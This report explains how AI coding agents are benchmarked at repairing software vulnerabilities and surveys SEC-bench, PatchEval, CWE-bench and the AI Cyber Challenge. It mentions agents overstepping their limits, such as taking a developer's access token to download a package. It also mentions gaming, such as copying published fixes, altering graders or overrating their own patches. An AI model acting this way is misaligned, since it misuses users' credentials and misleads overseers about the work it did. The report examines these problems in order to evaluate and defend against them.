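# How well AI agents fix security vulnerabilities, and what checking and isolating their actions changes

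## What it means for an agent to fix a vulnerability

A software vulnerability is a flaw that lets someone read, change or disable things they shouldn't be able to. Remediation means changing the software so that nobody can exploit the flaw and the software still does its job. Developers have long done this by hand, and they now also give the work to coding agents, which are language models that read files, run commands and edit code in a loop until they submit a result. The quality of an agent's repairs and the safety of its behavior on the machine need to be assessed separately, because an agent that does well on one may do badly on the other.

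Much of the vocabulary comes from two public catalogues, CVE and CWE. A CVE is the public record of one particular vulnerability. The CVE Program's *Terminology* defines a CVE ID as a unique identifier for that vulnerability, which lets people be sure they are discussing the same one. A CWE is a type of weakness. MITRE's *About CWE* describes the Common Weakness Enumeration as a community-developed list of conditions that can, in some circumstances, contribute to vulnerabilities. The Open Source Security Foundation's glossary entry *Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE)* gives the example of SQL injection, which means inserting database commands into an input. A SQL injection vulnerability in a particular product gets a CVE ID once it is publicly known.

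### One mistake in three places

*CWE-bench* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Jagannath and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of audit-and-repair tasks, illustrates the defender's problem with a file server vulnerable to path traversal (CWE-22). Suppose the server shares a single folder, `/srv/share`, and has three handlers, functions that each answer one kind of request. One sends a file, one sends a preview of a file, and one sends several files as an archive. All three take a file name from the request and join it to the folder's path.

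A request for `report.pdf` opens `/srv/share/report.pdf`, as the programmer intended. A request for `../../etc/passwd` opens `/srv/share/../../etc/passwd`. The operating system reads each `..` as "go up one folder", so the server climbs out of the shared folder and returns `/etc/passwd`, the machine's list of user accounts. An attacker needs only one handler that does this, so the defender has to find all three. The defender also cannot switch off downloads, because the server exists to provide them.

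MITRE's *CWE-22* describes several obvious repairs that fail. If a filter deletes only the first `../` in a request, an attacker can add another. Deleting every `../` in a single pass also fails, because it turns `.../...//` into `../`. Checking that the full path begins with `/srv/share/` fails too, because `/srv/share/../../etc/passwd` passes the check. MITRE advises canonicalising the path before validating it, which means resolving the dots and symbolic links to find the file the path refers to, and only then deciding whether to open it. Here, every handler should refuse any resolved path outside `/srv/share`.

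### From repository to patch

An agent asked to fix a vulnerability is given a repository, which is the project's folder of source code, and a written instruction. The instruction may describe the flaw, or it may explain only what the server does and which attackers it should withstand. The model acts on the machine through an agent harness, such as Claude Code, Codex or OpenHands, which supplies tools, passes results back to the model and ends the run. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out that an evaluation of "an agent" evaluates the harness and the model together.

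*An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026) describes the run as a loop of turns. In each turn, the harness assembles the model's input from the instruction and the history. The model replies with tool calls, such as a search or a shell command. The harness executes them in a container, a packaged environment with its own files and processes, and adds the output to the history for the next turn.

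With the file server, the agent might first list the files and search the code for every line that opens a file. It reads the download handler, starts the server and sends it a request containing `../../etc/passwd`. The server returns the account list. The agent edits the handler, repeats the request and gets an error message instead. A hasty agent would submit its patch (the set of changes to the code) at this point, but a thorough one would first return to its search results and find the preview and archive handlers, which also open files.

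*Execution-Grounded Security Testing for Coding Agents in Software Engineering Pipelines* (2026) defines a coding agent partly by the fact that it acts with privileges delegated by a user or an automated pipeline, so the commands it executes in an ordinary run can change files, processes and configuration in the surrounding system.

### Why a repair is harder to grade than an attack

If an attack makes a server hand over its account list, that result proves the attack worked, which is why Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues call offensive success self-certifying. Blocking an attack is much weaker evidence of a fix, because the patch may stop that one request and let a variant through, or it may have removed the danger by removing the feature. Saltzer and Schroeder described the general difficulty in a 1975 tutorial, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. They wrote that preventing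 all unauthorised use is "a negative kind of requirement", and that proving a system meets it would require showing that its designers had anticipated every possible threat.

Graders therefore use a narrower check, called an oracle, to decide whether a patch passes. The simplest oracle takes a proof of concept (PoC), an input or program that triggers the vulnerability, and runs it again on the patched program. Here, the PoC is the request for `../../etc/passwd`.

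For memory bugs in C and C++, a sanitizer makes checking a patch close to automatic. A sanitizer is instrumentation that stops a program and reports when it misuses memory, for instance by writing past the end of a buffer. *SEC-bench* (Lee, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applies the agent's patch, compiles the project and reruns the original PoC. The patch succeeds if the project builds and the sanitizer no longer reports the vulnerability. A sanitizer can't check the file server's patch, because a program that reads `/etc/passwd` doesn't misuse memory. Someone has to write the exploit by hand, along with a check for whether it returned the forbidden file's contents.

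Rerunning a PoC also can't show whether an agent repaired the vulnerable function or deleted it, since deleting it will usually stop the sanitizer from reporting an error too. Lee and colleagues checked their reference patches for such deletions by hand. A reference patch is the fix that a benchmark's creators accept as correct, and one of its uses is to test the benchmark's checks. If they reject the reference patch or accept the unpatched repository, the task is broken. Similarity to the reference patch would be a poor way to score an agent, since many different programs behave identically. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) made that argument for generated code in general and scored programs by running tests on them instead.

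### The pass rule

Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues combine a security check and a functionality check in one formula:

**R = S × F**

S is 1 if the patched software blocks the exploits for the target vulnerabilities, and 0 if any of them still works. F is 1 if the tests of the existing functionality still pass, and 0 if they do not. R is the score for the attempt. For the file server, assuming that the exploits attack all three handlers and the functionality tests use all three, the rule gives these results:

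| What the agent submits | S | F | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| A correct check in the download handler only | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| All three handlers disabled | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| A correct check in all three handlers | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A patch that disables downloads altogether stops requests from fetching `/etc/passwd`, so S = 1. It also blocks requests for `report.pdf`, so the functionality tests fail and F = 0. The score is the product, 1 × 0 = 0. If it were the average, this patch would score one half, the same as doing nothing, and an agent could get half marks across a whole benchmark without repairing a single program.

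The score is only as reliable as the checks behind S and F. If the exploits attacked only the download handler, the patch in the second row would score 1 with two holes still open. A check can also reject a correct patch, for example if it requires one particular error message and the server refuses the request in different words. R = 1 therefore means that a patch blocked a given set of exploits and passed a given set of tests, which is evidence of a repair but not proof.

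### One attempt and four attempts

Language models can produce different output each time, so evaluators usually let an agent try each task more than once, each time starting from a fresh copy of the repository. Pass@1 is the average share of attempts that pass. Pass@4 is the share of tasks that the agent passes at least once in four attempts.

Retries can help one agent a lot and another not at all, even when both have the same pass@1. For example, two agents might each attempt four tasks four times. Agent A passes all four attempts on two tasks and none on the other two, while Agent B passes two of the four attempts on every task. Both pass 8 of 16 attempts, so both have a pass@1 of 50%. Agent A's pass@4 is also 50%, because it solved two of the four tasks at least once. Agent B's pass@4 is 100%, because it solved every task at least once.

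Chen and colleagues give the general estimator. If an agent makes *n* attempts at a task and *c* of them pass, then

$$\text{pass@}k = \text{average over tasks of}\left[1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}\right]$$

The fraction is the chance that *k* attempts, drawn at random from the *n*, are all failures. With *n* = 4, the bracket reduces to *c*/4 when *k* = 1, and when *k* = 4 it is 1 if any attempt passed and 0 otherwise, which matches the definitions above. The formula is useful when *n* is larger than *k*. With 2 passes in 10 attempts, it estimates pass@4 as 1 − 70/210, or about 67%. Treating 20% as the true success rate and computing 1 − 0.8⁴ gives 59%, but Chen and colleagues show that this shortcut is biased.

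Pass@4 also overstates an agent's practical value when nothing can pick the good patch out of the four. A benchmark's oracle can do this, but a maintainer with four candidate patches for an unfamiliar flaw has no such oracle and may merge a bad one. For unattended use, a stricter measure may be more relevant. Anthropic describes one called pass^k, the probability that all *k* attempts succeed. An agent with a 75% chance of success on each attempt has only about a 42% chance of succeeding three times in a row.

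### A correct patch and a safe run

Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues compute R on the final state of the repository, so two runs that end with identical files get the same score, however the agent produced them. Suppose the agent cannot build the file server because a package is missing. It searches the developer's home folder, finds an access token, and uses it to download the package from a private registry. If it then repairs all three handlers correctly, R is 1. Another agent that behaves acceptably and never leaves the project folder, but repairs only one of the three handlers, gets an R of 0.

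In evaluations, Anthropic distinguishes the outcome, which is the state of the environment when the attempt ends, from the transcript, which is the full record of what the agent did, including its tool calls and their results. Whether the patch is correct is part of the outcome, but judging whether the agent acted safely requires the transcript or, better, records that the agent cannot alter, because a command may do more than its printed output shows.

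An agent's conduct can also make its score misleading. An agent with open internet access might find the maintainers' published fix and copy it, which would count as a repair under R even though the agent hadn't diagnosed the vulnerability.

### Action mediation and isolation

Saltzer and Schroeder pictured protection as a wall around each object that needs it, with a guarded door. The two families of safeguards for coding agents fit that picture quite well, with isolation as the wall and action mediation as the guard.

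Action mediation means intercepting an action that the agent proposes and allowing, changing or refusing it before it takes effect. *AgentBouncer* (2026) contrasts this with approaches that observe events and react after they have occurred, when a file may already be gone. *Metis* (2026) mediates at the tool interface, where it examines a call that the model has proposed. *AgentBouncer* mediates at a lower level, on the system calls through which programs request files and connections from the operating system. The level matters because "run the test suite" looks harmless as a tool call, even if one of the test scripts then reads a private key.

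Mediation rests on a principle that Saltzer and Schroeder called complete mediation, which requires the system to check every access to every object for authority. They were suspicious of designs that save time by remembering an earlier decision, since the authority may have changed. They also wanted systems to refuse access by default, because people soon notice a rule that wrongly stops their work, while one that wrongly permits access can go unnoticed for years. MITRE's advice to accept only file names of a known good form, rather than rely on spotting bad ones, applies much the same reasoning inside the file server.

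*Turning Interaction History into Execution State* (2026) describes a mediator that is unrelated to security and examines each command to avoid repeated work. It may run the command, return an earlier result instead, or run it and add a note that the agent seems to be repeating itself. By default, it lets through commands it cannot interpret, which is sensible for saving time but would be a serious defect in a mediator meant for security.

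Isolation means limiting which files, processes and networks an agent can reach, whatever it tries to do, without having to judge individual actions. *Code as Agent Harness* (2026) lists containers and microVMs (small virtual machines) as typical ways to do this. Chen and colleagues already needed isolation in 2021 to run short generated Python programs. Ordinary containers can share resources with the host machine, so the researchers used gVisor, a container runtime that emulates those resources. They also added firewall rules that blocked all connections except those needed to control the experiment.

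An isolated agent's access should follow least privilege, another of Saltzer and Schroeder's principles, which holds that every program and every user should operate with only the privileges the job requires. To repair the file server, an agent needs to read and edit the repository, run the compiler and the tests, and reach the server on a local port. It doesn't need the developer's access tokens or the company's production database. If an agent with this limited access makes a mistake or follows a malicious instruction hidden in a file, it can damage only what it can reach.

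An agent in a container can still delete the project's tests, because the repository is in the container too. A mediator can refuse the deletion if someone has written a suitable rule or if the component judging the action identifies it as dangerous. But it may also refuse a deletion that the repair needed. This is utility loss, which means that legitimate work fails, or the agent abandons it, because a safeguard intervened. Isolation also causes utility loss. With the network closed, the file server may not build because a library is missing, and the agent may then submit a patch that it could not test.

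## Benchmarks built from published vulnerabilities

The easiest way to get a vulnerability with a known fix is to take one that maintainers have already fixed in public. In the project's version history, the commit (a saved set of changes) that fixed the flaw provides a reference patch, and the version just before it is the vulnerable program. Benchmark builders find such fixes through CVE records or fuzzing reports. Fuzzing feeds a program large numbers of generated inputs until one crashes it, and Google's OSS-Fuzz service does this continuously for open-source projects.

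### Turning a record into a task

Suppose the file server's path traversal flaw has a CVE ID. A benchmark builder finds the commit that fixed it, goes back to the version before that commit and installs the libraries that version needs. The builder then sends the request for `../../etc/passwd` and checks that the account list comes back, because the flaw has to reproduce before anyone can grade a repair. Next, the builder packages everything in a container so that every agent starts from the same state. Finally, the builder applies the maintainers' fix and repeats the request, which should now fail.

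A CVE record rarely contains enough to do all this. Lee and colleagues' SEC-bench paper cites earlier research in which nearly 40% of disclosures had no working PoC or needed manual repair. For *PatchEval*, Wei, Zeng and colleagues (2025) looked for public PoCs for 1,000 CVEs. They found them for 442 and got 192 to work, allowing two hours for each. They tried to write PoCs for the other 558 under the same time limit and succeeded for 38. As a result, agents can run tasks for only 230 of the 1,000 vulnerabilities.

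*CVE-Factory* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses six agents in sequence to turn published vulnerabilities (CVEs) into benchmark tasks. One gathers technical details, and another writes the instruction, the tests and a reference fix. A third builds the container without seeing the tests or the fix, so that it can't tailor the environment to them. The remaining three check that the flaw reproduces, that the fix removes it, and that the whole package works. The process takes an average of 48 minutes per CVE, compared with the 5 to 24 hours that experts report needing.

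People still need to check the output. The agents attempted 554 recent CVEs and reported success on 499, but manual review rejected 187 of those. In 94 of the rejected cases, the agents had written a mock-up of the vulnerable software instead of installing the actual software, although in 42 of these the software was unavailable, for instance because it was behind a paywall. Other rejected tasks had tests that searched the source code for certain text and never ran an attack, so an agent could pass them by changing the right words.

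### SEC-bench, step by step

SEC-bench covers C and C++, where a sanitizer can serve as the oracle. Lee and colleagues began with 38,201 entries from OSV, a public database of vulnerabilities in open-source software. They collected bug reports from sites such as GitHub and found enough documentation for 4,836 entries. They wrote container configurations for the projects and kept the 898 candidates that came with a sanitizer report.

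Three agents worked on each candidate in turn, under a manager agent that reviewed their results and sent poor work back. The builder compiled the vulnerable version. The exploiter looked for a PoC in the bug report and wrote one if it found none. The fixer read the commits that might contain the fix and merged the relevant changes into one patch, since maintainers often spread a fix over several commits and mix it with other work. If no commit was suitable, the fixer wrote its own patch, so some reference patches in SEC-bench may not be the developers' own.

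The builder succeeded on 81.7% of the 898 candidates, the exploiter on 39.4% of those, and the fixer on 69.2% of the ones that remained. Overall, 200 candidates (22.3%) passed all three stages. Each verification cost $0.87 on average.

Two of the researchers then inspected the results by hand. Some bug reports contained the developers' patch, or a link to the commit with it, and the researchers removed these because an agent could copy them. They also used scripts to check that each reference patch applied to the starting version and stopped the PoC. Seventeen tasks failed, so the researchers had to move them to a different starting commit.

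The agent under test gets a description of the vulnerability, the repository, build commands and a working proof of concept. It also gets the call stack, which lists the functions that were running when the program crashed. The call stack helps a lot because the average project has 482,000 lines of code and the average reference patch edits about 17 of them.

Some projects lost a much larger share of their candidates than others. PHP, a large and complicated codebase, supplied 48 of the 898 candidates but only 2 of the 200 final tasks. Five projects (gpac, ImageMagick, mruby, LibreDWG and njs) account for 132 of the final tasks. A SEC-bench score therefore mostly reflects performance on flaws that an agent of 2025 could reproduce in a few media tools, file parsers and small interpreters.

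### How the other benchmarks differ

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built *VulnRepairEval* from Python vulnerabilities because Python environments are comparatively easy to set up. They started with 448 CVEs and kept 23. They run each exploit in two containers, one with the vulnerable code and one with the patched code, so that the patch is the only difference. The model receives only the vulnerable files, not the whole repository, and has to find the flaw and return a patch.

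AutoPatchBench, part of Meta's CyberSecEval 4 suite (2025), contains 136 C and C++ vulnerabilities found by fuzzing, with verified fixes from ARVO, a dataset of reproducible OSS-Fuzz bugs. In *PATCHBENCH*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) describe how AutoPatchBench's oracle tests patches against the original PoC and inputs from a further round of fuzzing. The oracle also compares the internal state of functions in the agent's version with the state in a correctly patched one. They point out that this comparison may reject good patches, because two programs can behave identically and still have different intermediate values. Meta's documentation suggests running the benchmark on a machine with at least 80 processors and 8 terabytes of storage.

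PatchEval, by Wei and colleagues, covers Go, JavaScript and Python. It can either give the model the vulnerable functions or require the model to find them. LiveCVEBench, which Luo and colleagues built from CVE-Factory's output, has 190 tasks in 14 languages. Each task's instruction reads like a user's complaint, and more than a quarter of the tasks need several containers, such as one for a web server and one for its database. *Vul4Py* (2026) has 100 Python vulnerabilities from 60 projects. Each comes with an exploit test, which fails on the vulnerable version and passes on the fixed one, and with the project's own tests, which pass on both.

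| Benchmark | Runnable tasks | Languages | What the model or agent is given | What a patch must pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEC-bench | 200 in 2025, later 300 | C/C++ | Description, sanitizer report, PoC, repository | The program builds and the PoC no longer triggers the sanitizer |
| VulnRepairEval | 23 | Python | The vulnerable files | The original exploit fails |
| AutoPatchBench | 136 | C/C++ | A bug found by fuzzing | The PoC, further fuzzing inputs and a comparison of function states |
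| PatchEval | 230 | Go, JavaScript, Python | Description, with or without the vulnerable functions | The PoC and unit tests |
| LiveCVEBench | 190 | 14 languages | A user's bug report and the repository | Vulnerability and functionality tests on the running system |
| Vul4Py | 100 | Python | The CVE, with file and line hints | The exploit test and the project's tests |

Neither SEC-bench nor VulnRepairEval runs functionality tests. In PatchEval, Wei and colleagues report results with and without unit tests, which gives an idea of how much this matters. DeepSeek-V3 wrote 53 patches that stopped the PoC, and 41 of them also passed the unit tests. For Gemini 2.5 Pro running in SWE-agent, an open-source agent harness, the numbers were 61 and 53. Across the 13 models and agents they tested, 5% to 23% of the patches that stopped the PoC failed the unit tests.

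Two sets of tests can disagree about a patch even when both check security and functionality. Luo and colleagues had CVE-Factory independently rebuild 215 of PatchEval's tasks, and 95% of its fixes passed PatchEval's expert-written tests. But CVE-Factory's own tests were sometimes stricter. For CVE-2021-21384, the experts' reference patch handles only Unix-style path traversal, while CVE-Factory's tests also include Windows-style paths. The same patch could therefore count as a repair in one benchmark and a failure in the other. Luo and colleagues also had an AI agent compare the two sets of tests. It rated 74% of CVE-Factory's tests as equal to or better than the experts', but this is weaker evidence than running one benchmark's patches against the other's tests.

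Results also differ across the benchmarks on whether agents do better than directly prompted models. In *Vul4Py*, the OpenHands agent repaired 41 of 100 vulnerabilities, while the best directly prompted model repaired 4 and a specialised repair tool repaired 2, all with the same underlying model. In PatchEval, the two approaches performed almost equally. When Wei and colleagues supplied the vulnerable functions, Gemini 2.5 Pro repaired 52 of 230 on its own at about $0.02 per task, and SWE-agent with the same model repaired 53 (23.0%, PatchEval's headline result) at $1.13 per task. In VulnRepairEval, the best model repaired 5 of 23, and an agent-style workflow with several rounds of feedback barely helped.

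Part of the explanation is probably that PatchEval gave the bare model the exact function to edit and an example of a similar fix, which removed most of the searching that an agent is useful for. This doesn't explain VulnRepairEval, where the most common failure was locating the vulnerability incorrectly, but that benchmark has only 23 tasks, so each repair changes the score by more than four percentage points.

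The choice of harness can matter as much as the choice of model. On LiveCVEBench, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 42.3% in the Terminus-2 harness and 27.8% in Claude Code. Luo and colleagues attribute the gap to system prompts, the standing instructions each harness gives the model. Claude Code's prompt did not require the agent to run tests before finishing, and models tended to overrate their fixes and stop too early.

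The name CVE-Bench needs some care, since at least three projects use it:

- One is a repair benchmark. Wei and colleagues list it with 509 vulnerabilities in Java, JavaScript, Python and PHP, and note that its code was not public when they wrote. Lee and colleagues criticise it for reusing a dataset whose labels are only 51% accurate.
- Another tests whether agents can attack web applications, so its scores have nothing to do with repair.
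- The third is a small repair benchmark by the developer giovannigatti, with 20 recent CVEs from 18 Python projects. Its creator left out fixes that needed major restructuring, and acknowledges that this skews the set toward compact patches.

CWE-bench, the source of the R = S × F rule, is a separate project again.

### From 34% to 97%

The best patching score on SEC-bench in 2025 was 34.0%, which Lee and colleagues got by running Claude 3.7 Sonnet in the OpenHands harness on all 200 tasks. On a sample of 80 tasks, the same model scored 33.8% in SWE-agent and 20.0% in Aider. These scores are noisy, since five runs of one cheaper combination of model and harness averaged 30.0% with a standard deviation of 7.9%.

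Many of the failures were also basic errors in producing the patch. OpenHands produced patches in the wrong format in 62% of its failed attempts. In one task it changed about 7,000 lines, while the other two harnesses changed fewer than ten. These errors are weak evidence of whether a model can understand a memory bug, and a better harness can prevent them.

In 2026, Shen and colleagues ran SEC-bench again with newer agents. Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol passed 97.3% of the tasks with a budget of at most $5 per task. The two results aren't directly comparable, because SEC-bench had grown to 300 tasks, some of them from OSS-Fuzz, and both the model and the harness had changed. But those differences are unlikely to account for a gap of 63 points, so the earlier 34% figure is out of date.

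Training on this sort of task can also raise a model's score quickly. Luo and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-32B, a fairly small open model, on about 4,000 recordings of Claude Opus 4.5 working on CVE-Factory tasks. Qwen's score rose from 5.3% to 35.8% on LiveCVEBench and from 5.7% to 23.6% on PatchEval. The training and test tasks did not overlap, so the model must have learned more than the answers to its training tasks. Luo and colleagues report that after training it explored the code for longer and tested its fixes before submitting them.

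SEC-bench's 97.3% result may overstate how many vulnerabilities were repaired, because the oracle reruns only one proof of concept (PoC). An agent may also be able to look up the fix. *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (2026) lists git history and internet access among the ways to do so. Even without access to either, the model may have seen the fix during training, since every SEC-bench task comes from a public vulnerability.

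### Measuring near-copies

Shen and colleagues tested for this last possibility by measuring how closely the agents' patches resembled the developers'. Comparing only the raw text would miss many similarities. In one task, from the image library OpenEXR, Codex added the same boundary check as the developers, in the same place and with the same return value, but it worded the error message differently, added a comment and changed a loop bound elsewhere.

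Their measure, DiffBLEU, builds on BLEU, a score from machine translation that counts the short runs of words two texts have in common. It combines four scores, each between 0 and 1:

$$\text{DiffBLEU} = 0.3\,\text{BLEU}(\Delta_r,\Delta_c) + 0.3\,\text{BLEU}_w(\Delta_r,\Delta_c) + 0.2\,\text{Match}_{\text{ast}}(C_r,C_c) + 0.2\,\text{Match}_{\text{df}}(C_r,C_c)$$

Here Δr is the developers' patch and Δc is the agent's, while Cr and Cc are the relevant code around each patch.

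The first two terms compare the patches themselves. Before counting, DiffBLEU removes comments and replaces literal values, such as the text of an error message, with placeholders. It also treats added and deleted lines separately, because adding a check and deleting the same check are opposite edits. The second term, BLEU_w, gives extra weight to programming keywords such as `if` and `return`.

The other two terms compare the surrounding code. Match_ast measures how much of the syntactic structure is the same, and Match_df measures how much of the data flow is, meaning which values feed into which variables.

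Shen and colleagues count a patch as memorised if it scores above 0.75. Similar wording can contribute at most 0.6 to the score and similar surroundings at most 0.4, so neither is enough alone. Even if the surroundings match perfectly, the two wording scores must average more than about 0.58.

To choose the threshold, the researchers had another model, Kimi K2.6, write patches for 100 ARVO tasks. Three security researchers independently judged whether each patch was substantially similar to the developers' fix, and the majority decided. On a second sample of 100 tasks, the threshold produced no false positives, and the humans had called only 1.1% of the patches below it similar.

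The agreement is good, but the sample is small. A rate of 1.1% is consistent with one missed patch among roughly 90 below the threshold, which would leave only about ten above it. The finding of "no false positives" would then be based on about ten patches, all from a model that the main study didn't use.

The main study used SEC-bench's 300 tasks to compare models working alone with agents. A model working alone received the sanitizer report and the code the developers had changed, and wrote a patch without running anything. An agent had the whole repository and could compile the program and rerun the PoC.

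| Model | Near-copies, model alone | Near-copies, as an agent |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 8.3% | 22.0% (Codex) |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 10.7% | 27.7% (Claude Code) |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 13.0% | 24.3% (OpenHands) |
| Average | 11% | 25% |

The rise occurred even though the bare model had been shown where the developers made their fix, while the agent had to find the place itself. Shen and colleagues suggest that an agent gathers better context from the repository, and that this helps the model recall more. The rise could also occur without more recall. An agent can test and revise a patch, so it probably produces more correct patches, and correct patches for the same bug tend to look alike.

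### What similarity can show about recall

A high DiffBLEU score shows that two patches are nearly the same, but not why. Many memory bugs have one obvious repair, such as a length check just before a write to a buffer, and two programmers might well write the same line independently. A low score doesn't rule out recall either, because a model might remember which function was at fault and write the fix in its own way. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that they can't trace a patch to particular training data, since AI companies don't publish what they train on.

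Changing the tasks gives somewhat better evidence. For PatchBench, their own benchmark, Shen and colleagues moved old vulnerabilities into newer versions of the same projects and rewrote the surrounding code. The share of near-copies among the same three agents fell to between 0% and 1.4%. But they also picked vulnerabilities whose fix lies away from the crash, and about 40% of the agents' patches scored zero because they edited a different place. That alone would have made near-copies rarer, so the fall can't be attributed entirely to blocked memory.

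Another approach is to compare vulnerabilities from before and after a model's training data ends. Lee and colleagues did this with 15 tasks from each period. GPT-4o repaired 5 of the older ones and 6 of the newer ones, while Claude 3 Haiku repaired 3 older and 2 newer. They found no significant difference, but with so few tasks only a very large effect would have shown up.

Luo and colleagues split the CVEs in LiveCVEBench by each model's release date and found that nearly every model did worse on those published afterwards. They think this is because models know the older codebases better and find the right file sooner, not because they memorised exact patches. Qwen3-Coder made its first successful edit after 6.4 steps on the older CVEs and after 10.3 on the newer ones. If they are right, training data can raise a model's score without the model reproducing any of the original fix, and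 DiffBLEU would not detect this.

Near-copying can't explain Codex's 97.3% pass rate. Codex passed about 292 of the 300 tasks, and 66 of its patches (22.0%) were near-copies. If both figures describe the same patches, and every near-copy was pure recall and passed, excluding all 66 leaves 226 passes in 234 tasks, or 96.6%. Some of those passes could still come from looser forms of recall, or from an oracle that checks only whether one PoC still triggers the sanitizer.

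## Benchmarks in which the agent must find the flaw itself

Benchmarks built from published vulnerabilities usually give the agent information about the flaw, such as a description, an input that triggers it, or the file it is in. Someone auditing code for unknown flaws has none of this. Other benchmarks therefore give the agent a vulnerable repository and leave it to find the flaw. Many of them also plant new flaws, so that models can't recall a published fix.

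How much a benchmark tells the agent about a flaw and whether that flaw is already public are independent choices, as a comparison table by Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues shows. *CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026) has 920 tasks in C and C++ and tells the agent nothing about the flaw. *SecProbe* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes it as covering the whole job, from discovering the flaw and writing a proof of concept (PoC) to repairing the flaw without breaking the program. But the flaws are public OSS-Fuzz bugs, so a model could have memorized the fix. *ZeroDayBench* (Lau, Sloot and colleagues, 2026) has only 22 tasks, in six languages, but its flaws are planted. It also gives the agent one of five levels of information, which should help distinguish agents that can't find a flaw from those that find it but can't fix it.

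### The AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA, a US defence research agency, ran the AI Cyber Challenge from 2023 to 2025 to encourage systems that find and patch flaws without human help. In *SoK*, Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) studied the final using the organisers' database and the code of all seven finalists. Some of these researchers had competed in the challenge, including members of the winning team.

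The final ran for about 143 hours, and each team had $85,000 of cloud computing and $50,000 of model credits. It contained 63 flaws, 40 in C and 23 in Java, in versions of open-source projects such as curl and Wireshark. Experts wrote most of the flaws by hand, modelling them on past vulnerabilities. For 33 flaws, a system had to search an entire repository. The other 30 were in recent code changes of 163 to 1,407 lines, which greatly narrowed the search.

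A patch earned up to 6 points and a PoC up to 2, with more points for faster work. The organisers tested each patch against the PoCs from every team, so a system couldn't succeed just by blocking its own PoC.

The seven systems together found 54 of the 63 flaws (86%) and patched 43 (68%), according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). The average cost was about $152 per task. No single system matched these combined totals. The winner, Team Atlanta, submitted 37 patches that counted toward its accuracy, and 31 of them were correct.

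The scores also depended heavily on whether the systems kept running. Wireshark needed about a terabyte of disk space once compiled, and Zhang and colleagues suspect this is why the second- and third-placed systems scored little afterwards. They estimate that a system that reliably applied fairly standard techniques would have finished in the top three.

### Patches that passed every automatic check

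The organisers also checked patches by hand after the contest. *PatchIsland* (2026) explains that a patch therefore had to be correct, not just stop the PoC and pass the functionality tests. Zhang and colleagues later measured the effect of this kind of review.

They ran two patching agents, Claude Code and MultiRetrieval (a minimal agent taken from Team Atlanta's system), on all 63 flaws. Both received a PoC and the crash report, so they didn't have to find the flaw. A patch passed the automatic checks if the project built, the PoC stopped working and the functionality tests passed. Two experts then judged whether each passing patch was correct. The table compares the results with the contest accuracy of the top two teams.

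| System | Patches considered | Wrong | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, after the contest | 53 that passed every automatic check | 20 | 37.7% |
| MultiRetrieval, after the contest | 57 that passed every automatic check | 26 | 45.6% |
| Team Atlanta, in the contest | 37 submitted | 6 | 16.2% |
| Trail of Bits, in the contest | 24 submitted | 5 | 20.8% |

Automatic checks alone would have credited Claude Code with repairing 53 of the 63 flaws. After the experts' review, the number was 33.

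Some of the wrong patches treated only the symptom. When a program got stuck in an infinite loop, for example, the agents often added a fixed limit on the number of iterations without fixing the loop itself. Other patches changed what the program did. One patch to an image library stopped a crash but produced the wrong colours along edges. Another was supposed to prevent a program from unpacking an archive's files outside the intended folder, but it rewrote relative symbolic links as absolute paths when it should only have checked where they led.

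Shen and colleagues, who later reran the top three contest systems on PatchBench, cite this study as finding that 16% to 38% of patches that pass every automatic check are still wrong. That range runs from Team Atlanta's figure to Claude Code's and omits MultiRetrieval's 46%. The two figures also measure different things. A contest patch could count as wrong for failing an automatic check, if another team's PoC still worked against it, whereas all 53 of Claude Code's patches had passed the automatic checks. The 38% and 46% figures are therefore better evidence of what automatic checks miss than Team Atlanta's 16%.

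Zhang and colleagues note that the more accurate contest systems tested patches against several PoCs, fuzzed the patched program or had a model review the patch. These checks are a plausible reason for the systems' lower error rates, but nobody has removed them one at a time to see which helped.

### CWE-bench

CWE-bench, the source of the R = S × F pass rule, has 250 tasks covering 185 CWEs in eight languages. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues start each task from a real open-source repository with a known CVE and inject new vulnerabilities of a single type. The agent gets the repository and an instruction that describes the system and the attackers it should withstand. The agent isn't told what the weakness is or how many places it affects. It has one hour and can connect only to its model's API.

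When a repository has a known CVE, an agent that relies on memory may submit the published fix. That fix doesn't remove the new flaws, and the researchers check that every verifier (the program that grades the patch) rejects it.

Of the 250 tasks, 100 are public and 150 are held out. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 67.2% on the public tasks and 67.0% on the held-out ones, and the average gap across all eleven agents was 2.7 points. Because the public tasks were also new, this mainly suggests that the two sets are about equally difficult. If later models do much better on the public set than on the held-out set, that will be a sign they trained on it.

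#### Correcting the verifiers

The contest audit shows that a grader can easily accept a bad patch. To find such errors in CWE-bench, Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues used panels of AI judges. Each judge received the instruction, a description of the planted flaw and the reference patch. It worked in its own copy of a patched repository, where it could build the project and run tests. It accepted a patch only if the patch closed the flaw, blocked variants of the attack, preserved legitimate behaviour, did not alter the grading mechanism and produced a program that built and ran.

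The researchers then read the attempts on which the judges and the verifier disagreed. When a verifier had rejected a good patch, they replaced checks that assumed the reference patch's structure with checks of the program's behaviour. When it had accepted an incomplete repair, they added more attacks. The final score does not include the judges' verdicts.

This process can miss mistakes that the judges and the verifier share. The researchers also reviewed every task by hand, which should catch some of these, but they don't report an error rate for the finished verifiers.

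#### Scores, retries and costs

Eleven agents made four attempts at each task. The table shows the four leaders, along with three cheaper agents.

| Model | Harness | Pass@1 | Pass@4 | Cost per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Claude Code | 67.1% | 79.2% | $1.85 |
| Muse Wonder | OpenCode | 66.1% | 78.8% | $2.73 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Antigravity | 65.0% | 77.2% | $3.70 |
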